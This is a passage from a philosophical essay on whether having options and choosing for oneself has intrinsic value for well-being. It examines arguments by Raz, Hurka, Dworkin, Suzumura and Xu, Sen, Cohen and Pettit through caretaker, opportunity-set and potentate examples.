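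The obvious objection to premise 1 is that many people have lived in societies where parents chose their children's trades and spouses, and some of them seem to have lived well. Raz accepts this. He claims only that autonomy is necessary for people in societies like ours, where marriage and work have been remade around individual choice and someone who can't choose can't do well at either. A happy blacksmith who followed his father's trade in a society without such choice is therefore not a counterexample. Raz's narrower claim also makes the value of authorship depend on social arrangements. If everyone had a caretaker, and marriage and work had changed accordingly, his argument might no longer give a ward grounds for complaint.

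Thomas Hurka, in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), makes no such concession. His argument is about how much of the world is a person's own doing:

1. It is good in itself to be an agent, that is, to have an effect on the world and determine facts about it, and more of this is better.
2. Someone who picks the best of ten options determines that she gets it, and also that the other nine don't happen. Someone who has only the best option determines less.
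3. So it is better in itself to choose from ten options than to have only the best of them.

Hurka says that a person with ten options can "say no nine times". Of all the arguments, this one fits Sen's case of the four lives most closely, because under it B, C and D have value as options the person turns down.

But Hurka's account also seems to give value to the wrong things. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, imagines that you offer an employee the chance to have her salary cut to any lower amount she likes. She is under no pressure to accept, and she declines. She has now rejected a great many options, but it is very hard to see what good this has done her. Hurka does allow for trivial options, meaning those that don't bear on goals that organise days or years of a life, but a large pay cut isn't trivial in that sense.

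Hurka might reply that these refusals have some value, but so little that we don't notice it. He accepts that some gains in autonomy aren't worth pursuing. A better reply would count only refusals of things that one had some reason to accept. The employee then gains nothing, while someone who gives up medicine for music gains something. That sounds right, but the value no longer lies in the number of facts a person determines, and Hurka's view becomes much closer to Raz's.

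Gustafsson argues more generally that freedom of choice can't be valuable in itself. The argument uses three options: buying insurance, skipping it, and getting it free. Sensible people disagree about whether to buy insurance, so if free choice is ever valuable in itself, {buy, skip} should offer better freedom than {buy}. Adding the free insurance shouldn't make that freedom worse. But {buy, skip, free} offers no better freedom than {free}, since every sensible person would take the free insurance. It follows that {free} offers better freedom than {buy}, which can't be right because there is nothing to choose in either case.

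One of these steps has to be given up, and Gustafsson thinks it should be the first. The economist Robert Sugden and the political theorist Peter Jones, who found an earlier version of the puzzle, think that people use "the value of choice" to mean either having options that would suit many different reasonable people or having a significant decision to make. If the decision is what matters, adding the free insurance does make things worse, because there is no longer anything to think about. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction comes back if we ask about the overall value of free choice, with both ideas included. But anyone who gives weight to significant decisions already has a reason to deny that extra options are always harmless overall, and can escape the paradox by accepting that a person can have too many options, or the wrong ones.

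### When an extra option makes things worse

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1982) argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* that an extra option can make people worse off even if they don't take it. This challenges a seemingly simple case for more choice, which Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice* explain: if you don't want the extra option you needn't take it, and if you do want it you are better off. In Sen's notation, Dworkin's claim is that moving from A/{A} (choosing A when it is the only option) to A/{A, B} (choosing A when B is also available) can be a change for the worse.

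Deciding takes time and requires finding things out, and some people lie awake over it. A person bears these burdens even if she ends up with exactly what she would have had anyway.

Once something is up to me, other people can also hold me responsible for it, including for not bothering to decide. Before prenatal testing existed, nobody could blame parents for having a child with a genetic condition, but now some people blame parents who declined the test. Scanlon returns to the subject in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, with the example of someone who is rushing to meet a deadline and clicks "Agree" on a long page of terms she hasn't read. She had a choice, in a way, but it may have done little except make her answerable for the result.

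Other people can also put pressure on anyone who has a choice. If parents could pick the sex of their children, some grandparents would insist on a boy. A couple who wanted to leave it to chance could still do so, but they would have to stand up to the grandparents, so they would be better off without the choice.

Dworkin still thinks choice has more than instrumental value. He values it as part of the life of a person who determines how she lives and whom others recognise as capable of doing so. Someone with no choices could not have such a life, but each additional choice doesn't necessarily make it better. This is a sensible position, and it explains why people can be outraged at the idea of a guardian who decides everything for them and still be grateful to an accountant who makes some decisions for them. On Dworkin's view, then, removing B, C and D matters only if it leaves the person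 with too little say over her life as a whole.

### Known tastes and a perfect provider

We can separate the explanations by supposing that a person knows her own tastes, that they will never change, and that her provider also knows them and never makes a mistake. She then gets exactly what she would have picked.

| Reason for wanting a choice | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Flexibility, learning about oneself, better predictions | Goes |
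| Non-specific value based on ignorance | Goes |
| Endorsement | Goes if she endorses what she gets anyway |
| Demonstrative value | Stays where the thing can express her care, skill or judgement |
| Symbolic value | Stays as long as other people decide for themselves |
| Credit | Stays for achievements, but not for conditions such as good health |
| Mill's use of the faculties | Stays, unless she uses them as fully elsewhere |
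| Raz's authorship | Stays in societies built around choice |
| Hurka's agency | Stays for every option she could have refused |
| Dworkin's self-determined life | Stays if she has too little say over her life as a whole |

She may also have a taste for choosing. People sometimes give up money to keep control of a decision, and if she is one of them, a provider who decides for her leaves one of her tastes unsatisfied. This is a reason to let her choose, but it is the same sort of reason as her preferring fish to liver. It doesn't support the claim that choosing would be good for someone who didn't care about it.

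The remaining reasons apply much more to some parts of life than to others. Careers, marriages and presents can express something about the person who chose them, call for judgement, and are among the things she would decide as the author of her own life, but none of this is true of clean water. If the provider sees only to her water, warmth and vaccinations, only symbolic value and Hurka's argument give her much reason to object, and Hurka's argument already had trouble with the pay cuts.

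They also differ over which loss matters. Suppose she goes from four lives to two. She still has a serious decision to make, so she can use her judgement, express herself and take credit for what she does with the life she picks. On Mill's account, she has lost almost nothing. On Raz's, it depends on whether two lives are an adequate range. Only Hurka's account implies that she must have lost something, because she now has two fewer lives to refuse.

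Mill and Raz, though, would question the assumption that her tastes are fixed, because they think people form their tastes partly by choosing. If she is sixty and has spent forty years finding out what she likes, a provider who takes over now works from tastes she formed herself. If she has had a provider since childhood, her tastes may be fixed only because she has never had occasion to change them.

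## Ranking outcomes together with the options they were chosen from

Someone who thinks it is bad in itself to lose options still has to weigh that loss against everything else in a life. A caretaker might close off three of a person's four possible lives and make the fourth much better than that person could have made it. Economists have tried to make such comparisons precise, starting with cases where only the options differ. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. She might choose it from a wide range of attractive careers, or enter it because no other career is open to her. Elementary evaluation treats the two situations as equally good.

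### Four attitudes to options

Suzumura and Xu (2006), in *Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism*, let Jill rank the two situations differently. Their basic unit is the *extended alternative*, a pair (*x*, *A*) in which someone chooses outcome *x* from the set of options *A*. It contains the same information as Sen's refined functioning *x*/*S*, but Suzumura and Xu ask how a person would rank all such pairs against each other. With only three careers, each career belongs to four sets of options, so there are twelve pairs to rank.

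We can write ≻ for "is better than", ~ for "is just as good as", ≽ for "is at least as good as", and *n*(*A*) for the number of options in *A*. Choice has intrinsic value for someone if, for some *x* and *A*,

(*x*, *A*) ≻ (*x*, {*x*}).

The outcome is the same on both sides, so she can't prefer the left side because choosing got her something better. She may still prefer it for reasons other than valuing choice for itself. She may dislike what other people think of someone who has no choice, which Scanlon calls the symbolic value of choice. The ranking also shows only what she thinks is better, and she could be wrong about her own well-being.

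Suzumura and Xu define four attitudes that a person might take.

| Attitude | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialism | Only the outcome matters | (*x*, *A*) ~ (*x*, *B*) |
| Strong consequentialism | The better outcome always wins, and the number of options breaks ties | If (*x*, {*x*}) ≻ (*y*, {*y*}), then (*x*, *A*) ≻ (*y*, *B*). If (*x*, {*x*}) ~ (*y*, {*y*}), then (*x*, *A*) ≽ (*y*, *B*) exactly when *n*(*A*) ≥ *n*(*B*) |
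| Extreme non-consequentialism | Only the number of options matters | (*x*, *A*) ≽ (*y*, *B*) exactly when *n*(*A*) ≥ *n*(*B*) |
| Strong non-consequentialism | The larger number of options always wins, and the outcome breaks ties | If *n*(*A*) > *n*(*B*), then (*x*, *A*) ≻ (*y*, *B*). If *n*(*A*) = *n*(*B*), then (*x*, *A*) ≽ (*y*, *B*) exactly when (*x*, {*x*}) ≽ (*y*, {*y*}) |

Suzumura and Xu connect extreme non-consequentialism with the slogan "Give me liberty, or give me death", but the attitude is odder than the slogan because, when a person's options include both death and a good life, an extreme non-consequentialist doesn't mind which one the person ends up with.

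Strong consequentialism is much easier to take seriously, and it shows that someone can agree that choice has intrinsic value without conceding much. A strong consequentialist thinks Jill is worse off if engineering is her only option, but also thinks a caretaker who can give Jill even a slightly better career should do so, however much that narrows her options.

### Why the options get counted

All of these attitudes except extreme consequentialism measure options by their number and ignore what the options are. The idea goes back to a theorem in Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, which ranks sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. The theorem has three conditions, or axioms:

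1. *No choice.* All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, so {a} ~ {b}.
2. *Some choice.* Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone, so {a, b} ≻ {b}.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare, and neither does removing an option that they share.

Together these allow only one ranking, on which a set offers more freedom exactly when it has more options, even though each sounds reasonable alone. We can see why from small sets. Since {a} ~ {b}, adding c to both gives {a, c} ~ {b, c}. Since {c} ~ {d}, adding b to both gives {b, c} ~ {b, d}. So {a, c} ~ {b, d}, and by repeating such steps we can show that any two sets of the same size offer the same freedom. We also have {a, b} ≻ {b}, and adding c gives {a, b, c} ≻ {b, c}, so three options always offer more freedom than two, and the same argument extends to larger sets.

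Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive principle". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. If counting can't be right, at least one of the three axioms must be wrong.

Foster weakens the axioms to find which one is responsible for ranking sets by counting their options. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower, one more ranking becomes possible, on which all sets offer the same freedom. If independence is also limited to adding options, and not removing them, other rankings become possible, on which options count up to some fixed number and any beyond that add nothing. These look a little like Raz's idea that people need an adequate range of options, although Raz wanted the options to be varied and worthwhile. But none of the rankings depends on what the options are,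 so Foster concludes that counting comes mainly from treating all one-option sets alike.

Ranking pairs might seem to avoid this, since nobody has to say that being an engineer without a choice is just as good as being a prisoner without a choice. But Suzumura and Xu show that counting comes back. They use two axioms:

- *Independence.* If *z* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then (*x*, *A*) ≽ (*y*, *B*) exactly when (*x*, *A* with *z* added) ≽ (*y*, *B* with *z* added).
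- *Simple indifference.* If someone chooses *x* from two options, it doesn't matter what the other option is, so (*x*, {*x*, *y*}) ~ (*x*, {*x*, *z*}).

Suppose Jill becomes an engineer, *x*, and her other options are either a and b or c and d. Simple indifference gives (*x*, {*x*, b}) ~ (*x*, {*x*, c}), and adding a to both sets gives

(*x*, {*x*, a, b}) ~ (*x*, {*x*, a, c}).

It also gives (*x*, {*x*, a}) ~ (*x*, {*x*, d}), and adding c to both sets gives

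(*x*, {*x*, a, c}) ~ (*x*, {*x*, c, d}).

So (*x*, {*x*, *a*, *b*}) ~ (*x*, {*x*, *c*, *d*}). In general, if two pairs have the same outcome, only the number of options can affect their ranking.

The axioms allow extra options to make things better, worse or no different, but for any given outcome, all extra options must have the same one of these effects. If Jill doesn't care whether she could have had the same engineering job in the office next door, she can't care whether she could have been a doctor or a teacher either. This is very hard to accept, because many people who see no value in a tenth brand of washing powder would still mind losing three of the four lives open to them.

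### Where the axioms fail

Pattanaik and Xu themselves blamed independence, because it ignores how similar the options are. By the first axiom, someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only by blue car. If both can now also travel by red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, although the red car gives the first person a new way of travelling and the second little more than a choice of colour.

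Simple indifference has a similar problem. Suzumura and Xu (2000), in *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*, consider someone who has to travel in a particular car. She may not mind if the only alternative was an identical car with a different serial number, but she may mind a lot if the alternative was a comfortable train. This is a fair counterexample to the axiom, but it differs from Sen's case of the four lives because she would rather have had the train.

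An obvious fix is to measure how different the options are, but this is difficult. Van Hees describes a proposal by Marlies Ahlert to rank sets of options by their range. Under this proposal, a country that lets people express only the two most extreme political opinions would offer as much freedom of speech as one that also allows every opinion in between.

Van Hees also tries letting an option add more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. Suppose people can go to Greece for one, two, three or four weeks, and all one-option sets still offer the same freedom. If we add 3 to {1} and to {4}, then {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. If we then add 2, which is one week from the nearest option in both sets, the order stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But adding 2 first and then 3 gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}, which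 contradicts the first result. Using the furthest option instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees thinks the trouble comes from considering only one of the distances.

Independence can also fail because a menu carries information. In an example of Sen's that Suzumura and Xu discuss, an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than return home. If he offers you a choice of tea or some heroin and cocaine, you may prefer to go home. The extra option reverses your ranking of tea and home, which violates independence. Something similar happens in ultimatum games, experiments in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other responds. Responders react very differently to an 80–20 split if the proposer could have offered an even one.

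A defender of independence can reply that tea with a drug dealer is a different outcome from tea with a harmless stranger. That seems right. The drugs matter because they are evidence about the host, so we can learn little from the example about the intrinsic value of options.

Sen's religious faster is a more serious problem for the axioms. He would rather fast than have a meal when both are open to him, but if he had to be either hungry with nothing to eat or fed with no chance to refuse, he might well prefer the meal:

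(meal, {meal}) ≻ (hunger, {hunger}).

Now add bread to both sets. By independence, having the meal when he could have had bread is better than going hungry when he could have had bread. By simple indifference, we can replace the bread with hunger in the first set and with the meal in the second, which gives

(meal, {meal, hunger}) ≻ (hunger, {hunger, meal}).

This means that he would rather eat than fast, which is false. So the two axioms together rule out the case that made refined functionings attractive. Independence seems to be the axiom to give up, because having the option of bread makes his going hungry a fast but adds very little to the value of the meal.

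### Sen's reply

Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu in the same issue of the journal, in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. According to van Hees, Sen thought that judging people's freedom without regard to what they prefer was a deeper flaw than independence.

*Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) discusses an example of Sen's in which a person who has twelve equally good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. If we measure freedom by the number of options, she now has more of it. Pattanaik and Xu later conceded that even people who believe in the intrinsic value of freedom would not normally call this an increase in her freedom.

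Van Hees, like Carter, thinks we can say how free someone is without knowing what she wants, but he accepts that her preferences matter to how valuable her freedom is. Well-being depends on that value, so Sen's objection applies to assessments of well-being even if van Hees is right about the concept of freedom.

Taking preferences into account doesn't settle what an unused option is worth, however. Potoms and Lauwers propose comparing sets by their best options and, if those are equally good, by how many such options there are. Under this rule, adding the option of being beheaded at dawn doesn't make a set better, but removing one of the twelve good options makes it worse. If someone's four possible lives are worth 10, 8, 5 and 1, only one of them is best, so the rule counts losing the other three as no loss. The rule therefore fits Sen's view of terrible options but not his suggestion,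 in his own case of the four lives, that losing the other three is a loss.

A later rule of Pattanaik and Xu's, which Potoms and Lauwers also describe, counts the options that some reasonable person might think best. It fits Sen's case much better, because it leaves out the beheading and keeps any of the four lives that reasonable people would choose. But it doesn't explain why, if someone would never choose the second life, it is good *for her* that other reasonable people would.

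### Some loss and a net loss

Suppose we could agree on how to measure options. We would still have to decide how much weight to give them, and simple counting is good enough to show what depends on this. Suzumura and Xu prove a general result for a finite number of outcomes. If a person's ranking satisfies independence and simple indifference, and she never thinks that an extra option makes things worse (which excludes the cases that worried Dworkin), then she ranks pairs as if by a function

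*f*(*u*(*x*), *n*(*A*)),

where *u*(*x*) is how good the outcome is when it is the only option, and *f* never falls when *u*(*x*) or *n*(*A*) rises. The four attitudes are special cases. Another special case gives every extra option the same value, *k*:

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *u*(*x*) + *k* × (*n*(*A*) − 1).

This additive rule is only an illustration, and Suzumura and Xu don't recommend it. But it makes the arithmetic easy.

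Suppose engineering (*x*) is worth 10 to Jill and teaching (*y*) is worth 8. Two other careers, *z* and *w*, are also possible. We can compare engineering as her only option, engineering chosen from three careers, and teaching chosen from three careers.

| Rule | *x* from {*x*} | *x* from {*x*, *z*, *w*} | *y* from {*y*, *z*, *w*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong consequentialism | Second | Best | Worst |
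| Strong non-consequentialism | Worst | Best | Second |
| Additive rule | 10 | 10 + 2*k* | 8 + 2*k* |
| Additive rule, *k* = 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Additive rule, *k* = 2 | 10 | 14 | 12 |

If *k* is at all above 0, Jill loses something when *z* and *w* disappear, even though she still becomes an engineer. Sen's case of the four lives is meant to reveal this loss.

In the last column, engineering is not among Jill's options, so she makes no mistake by becoming a teacher. If a caretaker then makes her an engineer and gives her no choice, she gains 2 from the better career and loses the 2*k* that her options were worth. She is worse off only if *k* is above 1. At *k* = 0.5 she is better off, with 10 instead of 9, even though the caretaker has taken away something of intrinsic value.

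People who object to caretakers often need this stronger claim, because a capable caretaker will sometimes find a better life than the person could have found or reached for herself. Showing that choice has intrinsic value establishes only that *k* > 0. To show that Jill should turn the caretaker down, they would have to say how much her options are worth, and neither Sen's argument nor the axioms determine that amount. Someone could agree completely with Sen about the four lives and still advise her to accept.

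The critical value of *k* also depends on how many options she loses. If she could have chosen teaching from a set with twenty other careers, the caretaker leaves her worse off whenever *k* is above 0.1. This mostly shows how crude the rule is, though it may seem to help the critics. At *k* = 0.1, a hundred extra options are worth as much as a career in engineering.

It would make more sense if each extra option added less than the one before, but then independence fails again. Suppose the first extra option adds 2, the second adds 1, and any more add nothing. Teaching chosen from three careers is worth 11, which beats engineering with no choice at 10. Adding one more career to both sets leaves teaching at 11 but raises engineering to 12, so engineering now ranks higher. The ranking reverses because the extra career matters more to someone who had no alternatives than to someone who already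 had two. That seems a sensible view, and Raz's idea of an adequate range implies something like it, so the independence axiom is probably wrong.

### When one life is better in every way

Counting also fails when a set contains infinitely many lives, and it ranks ten ways of walking to work above a choice between walking and cycling. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, replace the count with something like a volume. They describe each life by its scores on several dimensions of well-being, such as nourishment and mobility. A life covers every combination of scores that is no higher than its own on any dimension. With two dimensions, the life (10, 3) covers a rectangle 10 units wide and 3 units high. A second life adds the part of its rectangle that the first doesn't cover, so a near-duplicate adds little, while a very different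 life may add a lot.

Fayard and colleagues then weight every point in the covered region. If *v*(*a*) is how much the person values the combination of scores *a*, the set is worth

Φ(*A*) = ∫ φ(*v*(*a*)) d*a*,

where the integral runs over the region that *A* covers. They call φ the *freedom-sensitivity function*. If φ rises steeply, the best lives count for much more than the rest, and the measure leans towards an *instrumental extreme*, on which a set is worth only as much as its best life. If φ rises slowly, variety counts for more, and the measure leans towards an *intrinsic extreme*. At that extreme, a person is free to reach a given level of well-being only if every way of reaching it is open to her.

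Two sets in their paper show the difference. One contains a single life, (10, 3), and the other offers a choice between (2, 10) and (5, 5). If a life's value is the sum of its scores, the single life is worth 13 and the other two are worth 12 and 10.

| Measure | Only (10, 3) | (2, 10) or (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental extreme | 13 | 12 |
| φ(*v*) = *v*² | 1,540 | 1,475.8 |
| φ(*v*) = *v* | 195 | 210 |
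| φ(*v*) = √*v* | 74.0 | 83.6 |
| Intrinsic extreme | 3 | 5 |

The single life ranks higher in the first two rows, and the choice ranks higher in the other three. So φ has much the same role as *k*, and anyone using the measure has to find out a person's φ, a task Fayard and colleagues leave to future research. The measure also scores only the set, not which life the person goes on to lead.

Fayard and colleagues assume that an option adds no freedom if another option is at least as good on every dimension. For instance, someone who can walk to work gains no freedom from the option of hopping there on one leg. This assumption deals with several earlier problems, since the options of being beheaded at dawn, buying a duplicate brand of washing powder and taking a pay cut add no freedom either.

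But it implies that a caretaker can sometimes close off a ward's other possible lives without her losing anything, however much she cares about freedom. Suppose the caretaker provides a life at (10, 10), and the ward's other possible lives are (2, 10) and (5, 5). The provided life covers everything the others cover, so with φ(*v*) = *v* the set is worth 1,000 whether or not it includes them. A different φ changes the number, but including the other lives still adds nothing. Under the additive rule, the ward would lose 2*k* if the caretaker closed them off.

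Fayard and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that, if the dimensions cover everything relevant, a rational person would always choose a life that no other life beats in this way. But this shows only that she wouldn't choose the inferior options, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who finds Sen's case of the four lives convincing.

In practice, a life provided by a caretaker will rarely be better in every way. The caretaker may be able to give someone the best available food, warmth and health all at once, but giving her the achievements of both a surgeon and a concert pianist would be much harder, because each takes most of a working life. If the caretaker makes her a surgeon, the pianist's life still includes achievements that the surgeon's lacks, so removing that option lowers the score.

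Someone might object that the provided life at (10, 10) is not better in every way, because it involves no choosing. We can try adding choosing as a third dimension, scored from 0 to 1. The provided life is then (10, 10, 0), and a life the ward chooses for herself might be (5, 5, 1). Neither is at least as good as the other on all three dimensions, so closing off the chosen life can now be a loss.

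The loss is now far too large. The provided life covers a region with no thickness, so its volume, and therefore its score, is 0 no matter how healthy and well fed the ward is. Fayard and colleagues mention the same effect in two dimensions, where adding (2, 0) to a set containing only (1, 1) leaves the area unchanged.

If the ward makes a few small decisions and we give her 0.1 for choosing, the result is less extreme. With φ(*v*) = *v* and value again the sum of the scores, the provided life is worth 100.5 and the chosen life 137.5. If we give her 0.2 instead, the provided life is worth 202, more than the chosen life. The ranking depends on how much choosing we think the ward does, and people may disagree about that even when they know all the facts. If the caretaker always gives her what she would have picked, some would score her at 0 because she never does the picking, while others would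 score her much higher because her preferences determine what she gets.

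## Choosing personally versus getting what one would have chosen

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen overemphasized choosing things for oneself. Babies don't choose their milk, and a man asleep under a mosquito net that his sister hung does nothing to avoid malaria, but the milk and the net still make their lives better. If goods can benefit people who do nothing, it isn't obvious why anyone measuring well-being should stress what people are *able* to do.

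### Cohen's charge of athleticism

Cohen starts from Sen's case against income and utility, which suggests that something between the two matters. Cohen calls it *midfare*, meaning the states that goods produce in a person and that affect how happy or satisfied she is. Being well nourished, for example, comes after having food and before enjoying an evening on a full stomach.

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) recounts Cohen's argument against Sen. Midfare covers both what goods enable people to do and what goods simply do for them. Cohen accuses Sen of using "capability" to mean all of midfare when arguing against income and utility, but in a narrower sense, which implies freedom, when drawing conclusions. If so, Sen has a good argument for looking at midfare but not yet one for looking at freedom. Cohen calls the resulting picture of a good life "athletic" and says it "overestimates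 the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

Pettit accepts that Cohen's charge of athleticism would be damaging if it were true. On Cohen's reading of Sen, people who flourished would be like health-conscious holidaymakers who rise early, walk hard, swim briskly and never lounge about. But Sen answered that "athleticism was never intended" and that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Other people's choices can greatly help someone live as she would like, and Sen counts that help as adding to her capability.

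This answer addresses the complaint about activity but not the complaint about the word. The example in *Equality of What?* of a disabled person who cannot get around shows that what goods do for people matters. It would show this just as well if the remedy were a driver who came every morning unasked. Pettit sets aside the complaint about the word because he thinks Sen's theory of freedom gives a separate reason to stress capability.

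### Indirect liberty

Sen developed that theory in his work on social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a ranking for society as a whole. In 1970 he published a theorem, known as the Liberal Paradox, about three conditions one might set for a method of doing this. It should work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, it should rank *x* above *y*. And at least two people should each have the final say over something in their own personal sphere, such as which book to read in bed. Sen proved that no method can meet all three conditions and still rank everything consistently.

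Critics asked what "decisive" meant. It could mean that a person can choose between two options herself, or only that the outcome depends on what she chooses or would have chosen. The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen prefers the wider one. He says a person has *indirect liberty* when someone else makes the choice but the outcome is what she would have chosen.

One of Sen's examples is an unconscious patient who would not have wanted a certain treatment. Her doctors withhold it, although they think this lowers her chances of recovery. Sen thinks they serve her liberty, even though she controls nothing at the time. He also thinks the police serve his liberty when they prevent street crime, because he doesn't want to be mugged, even though he doesn't control what they do.

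We learn little about well-being from either example. The doctors think the patient would have a better chance of living if they ignored her wishes, so her case shows at most that someone may be free without choosing. The obvious reason police work benefits people is that fewer of them get hurt.

Indirect liberty does change how we should describe the caretaker case. So far the caretaker has delivered *b*\* and closed off every other life, leaving *Q* = {*b*\*}. But a caretaker might deliver *b*\* because the ward would have chosen it, and stand ready to deliver a different life if she would have chosen that instead. The other lives are still within her reach, in a sense, though she never picks one. If indirect liberty is enough for capability, this ward has lost no capability, and anyone who still thinks she has lost something must believe that choosing for oneself matters.

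### What makes a preference decisive

Pettit agrees with Sen that people can be free without choosing for themselves. He thinks they need *decisive preference*, a preference that settles what happens because it is theirs. Always getting what one wants is not enough. We can see why by imagining three hospitals, each with an unconscious patient who is not given a drug she would have refused.

| Why she goes without the drug | If she had wanted it | If the doctors had wanted to overrule her |
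|---|---|---|
| The hospital has run out | She would still have gone without | They would have had nothing to give her |
| The doctors kindly respect her wishes | She would have got it | They would have overruled her |
| The law makes the doctors respect her wishes | She would have got it | The law would have stopped them |

A patient who gets the treatment she would have chosen only because the hospital has run out of the alternatives is merely lucky. If her doctors follow her preference out of kindness, it does affect what she gets, but only for as long as they stay kind. Pettit would call her free only if the law required the doctors to follow her preference.

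Someone's preference can be decisive without her giving any instructions. A gardener may guess what his employer wants, knowing that she will dismiss him if he guesses badly. Or he may plant whatever a neighbour with similar tastes suggests, which his employer allows only because it gives her the garden she likes. Pettit calls her control *virtual* because she does nothing while things go as she wishes but would step in if they didn't.

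Pettit reports that Cohen (1994), in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, accused Sen of finding indirect liberty where a person's preference merely happens to be satisfied. The police seem to be an example, because they would stop a mugging whatever the victim wanted. Pettit replies that the police act because citizens in general don't want muggings, and that citizens would force them to change if they stopped acting on that wish.

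That may be true of citizens as a group, but hardly of each citizen. Suppose a man has come to enjoy street fights and wants the police to leave him alone. They break up his fight anyway, as they would have if he had kept his old tastes and welcomed their help, so his preference makes no difference. Pettit himself says that citizens have this sort of control only "at a very modest level and in a collective form". Cohen's complaint therefore seems fair about the police, though not about the patient, whose doctors would have acted differently if she had wanted something else. It is simpler to say that the police give people an option, since anyone who wants to walk home at night can now do so safely.

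Pettit also requires a preference to be decisive whatever its content. A person is free to have A or B only if they would get A if they preferred A, and B if they preferred B. He argues, following Isaiah Berlin, that people could otherwise free themselves just by changing what they want. A prisoner, for example, would become free by coming to like prison.

Pettit reads Sen's objection to elementary evaluation as saying that when only life A is left, someone who wants A still gets it, but only because she is lucky enough to want it. This explains very well why she is less free, but less convincingly why she is worse off. We distrust the prisoner's contentment because he learned to want what he was stuck with. The person in Sen's example wanted A before the other lives disappeared, so we don't have that reason to distrust her contentment.

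In some parts of life, a decisive preference is also no substitute for choosing. Imagine a guardian who knows his ward's religion and habits perfectly. On a fast day he brings her no breakfast, though he would have if she had wanted any, and she sleeps until sunset. Her preference decided what happened, but few people would say that she fasted, because she never refused a meal. If she cares about fasting, she has missed something that no guardian could do for her, whereas she misses nothing when he hangs a mosquito net that she would have hung herself.

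Pettit assumes that what someone would have chosen expresses a disposition she has now. A student torn between law and music may have no such disposition, and may find out what she wants only by deciding. If so, her guardian could not base her career on what she would have chosen, however good he was at predicting her choices, because she does not yet have a preference for him to predict.

### The potentate

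Pettit adds a condition that Sen does not state, which we can call *favour-independence*. A preference should be decisive without depending on the goodwill of someone more powerful. His main argument for it has the same form as the argument about prison. If favour didn't matter, a woman who never gets her way because she is always annoying her masters could make herself free by learning to like them, to flatter them, or to hide what she was up to. Pettit thinks it absurd that anyone could become free by learning to grovel.

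The two arguments are less alike than they look. A prisoner who learns to love his cell still can't leave it, but the flatterer gains options, because once she is in favour she can have A or B as she likes. People often gain options by changing what they can put up with. A man who gets over his dislike of flying can take jobs he would have had to refuse before, and nobody finds that absurd. We dislike the flatterer's case because she has a master to flatter, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already think that having a master makes one unfree.

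Pettit also argues from the meaning of "decisive". He says that if I get my way only when some powerful person lets me, my preference isn't sufficient in itself to settle the matter. But no preference is sufficient in itself, since even whether I have toast or porridge depends on the baker, the electricity supply and last year's harvest. Pettit needs a reason to treat dependence on someone's goodwill differently from dependence on the weather, and he tells a story to try to provide one.

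An oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his enormous income on his very poor subjects. He sets up generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises public helicopter travel, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals in the world. The people flourish, and he will very probably carry on. He doesn't force any of this on them, and is happy for people not to use it.

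Pettit says that the subjects have good *prospects* of functioning but lack the *capability* to function. They can eat or not, as they prefer, but only because the potentate happens to be willing, and nothing obliges him to continue. Pettit grants that they are much better off than before. He then considers a worse case, in which they can protect or improve their prospects by humouring the potentate, his family and his favourites. They would live well, but their status as persons would be seriously damaged. Pettit concludes that a society should not readily give up capability for better prospects, and suggests that in normal circumstances perhaps it never should.

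"Never" seems too strong. Suppose a family has a legal right to a small bag of rice each month, which they don't need, and they can trade that right for the potentate's promise to fly their daughter abroad for an operation. If capability had absolute priority, they should keep their right to the rice. Pettit could reply that a child's illness isn't a normal circumstance, but families everywhere deal with serious illness.

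The potentate may change his mind, but that risk can't be Pettit's main point, because Pettit says the subjects lack capability however good their prospects are. Suppose there is a 99% chance each year that the potentate will continue his support. A neighbouring country provides the same things by law, but each year there is only a 95% chance that it can pay for them. Over ten years, the potentate's subjects have about a 90% chance of unbroken support, and the neighbours about 60%. If risk were the only problem, the subjects would be better placed than their neighbours. Pettit has to say that the neighbours nevertheless have something the subjects lack.

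Pettit argues that guaranteeing people good food and medicine would not free them from depending on the favour of the powerful if they had no right to refuse. He calls such a guarantee functioning *assurance*. It is meant to hold whether or not anyone powerful likes them. But he argues that whoever has the power to stop people opting out presumably also has the power to stop them opting in, so people would have to stay on good terms with whoever held that power.

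Compulsory schooling seems to separate the two. A truancy officer can take a boy back to school, but if she tried to keep him out of it, his parents could go to court. Pettit might reply that the state behind the officer could close the schools. But his own account of democracy explains what can restrain a state. Governments fear how citizens will react, activists speak up for people like themselves, and some rules ensure that those who govern share the losses of the governed. If these checks can restrain a state that lets people opt out, they can presumably restrain one that doesn't.

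So favour-independence does not explain what is wrong with a guaranteed good life that one may not refuse. A ward whose caretaker has no power to stop providing for her depends on nobody's goodwill, so her complaint has to be that she can't refuse. Pettit finds something appalling in forcing people to function well, but he doubts that this will persuade critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, who would call the freedom to go without food or medicine a luxury if it left people functioning less well.

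### Whether dependence makes a life go worse

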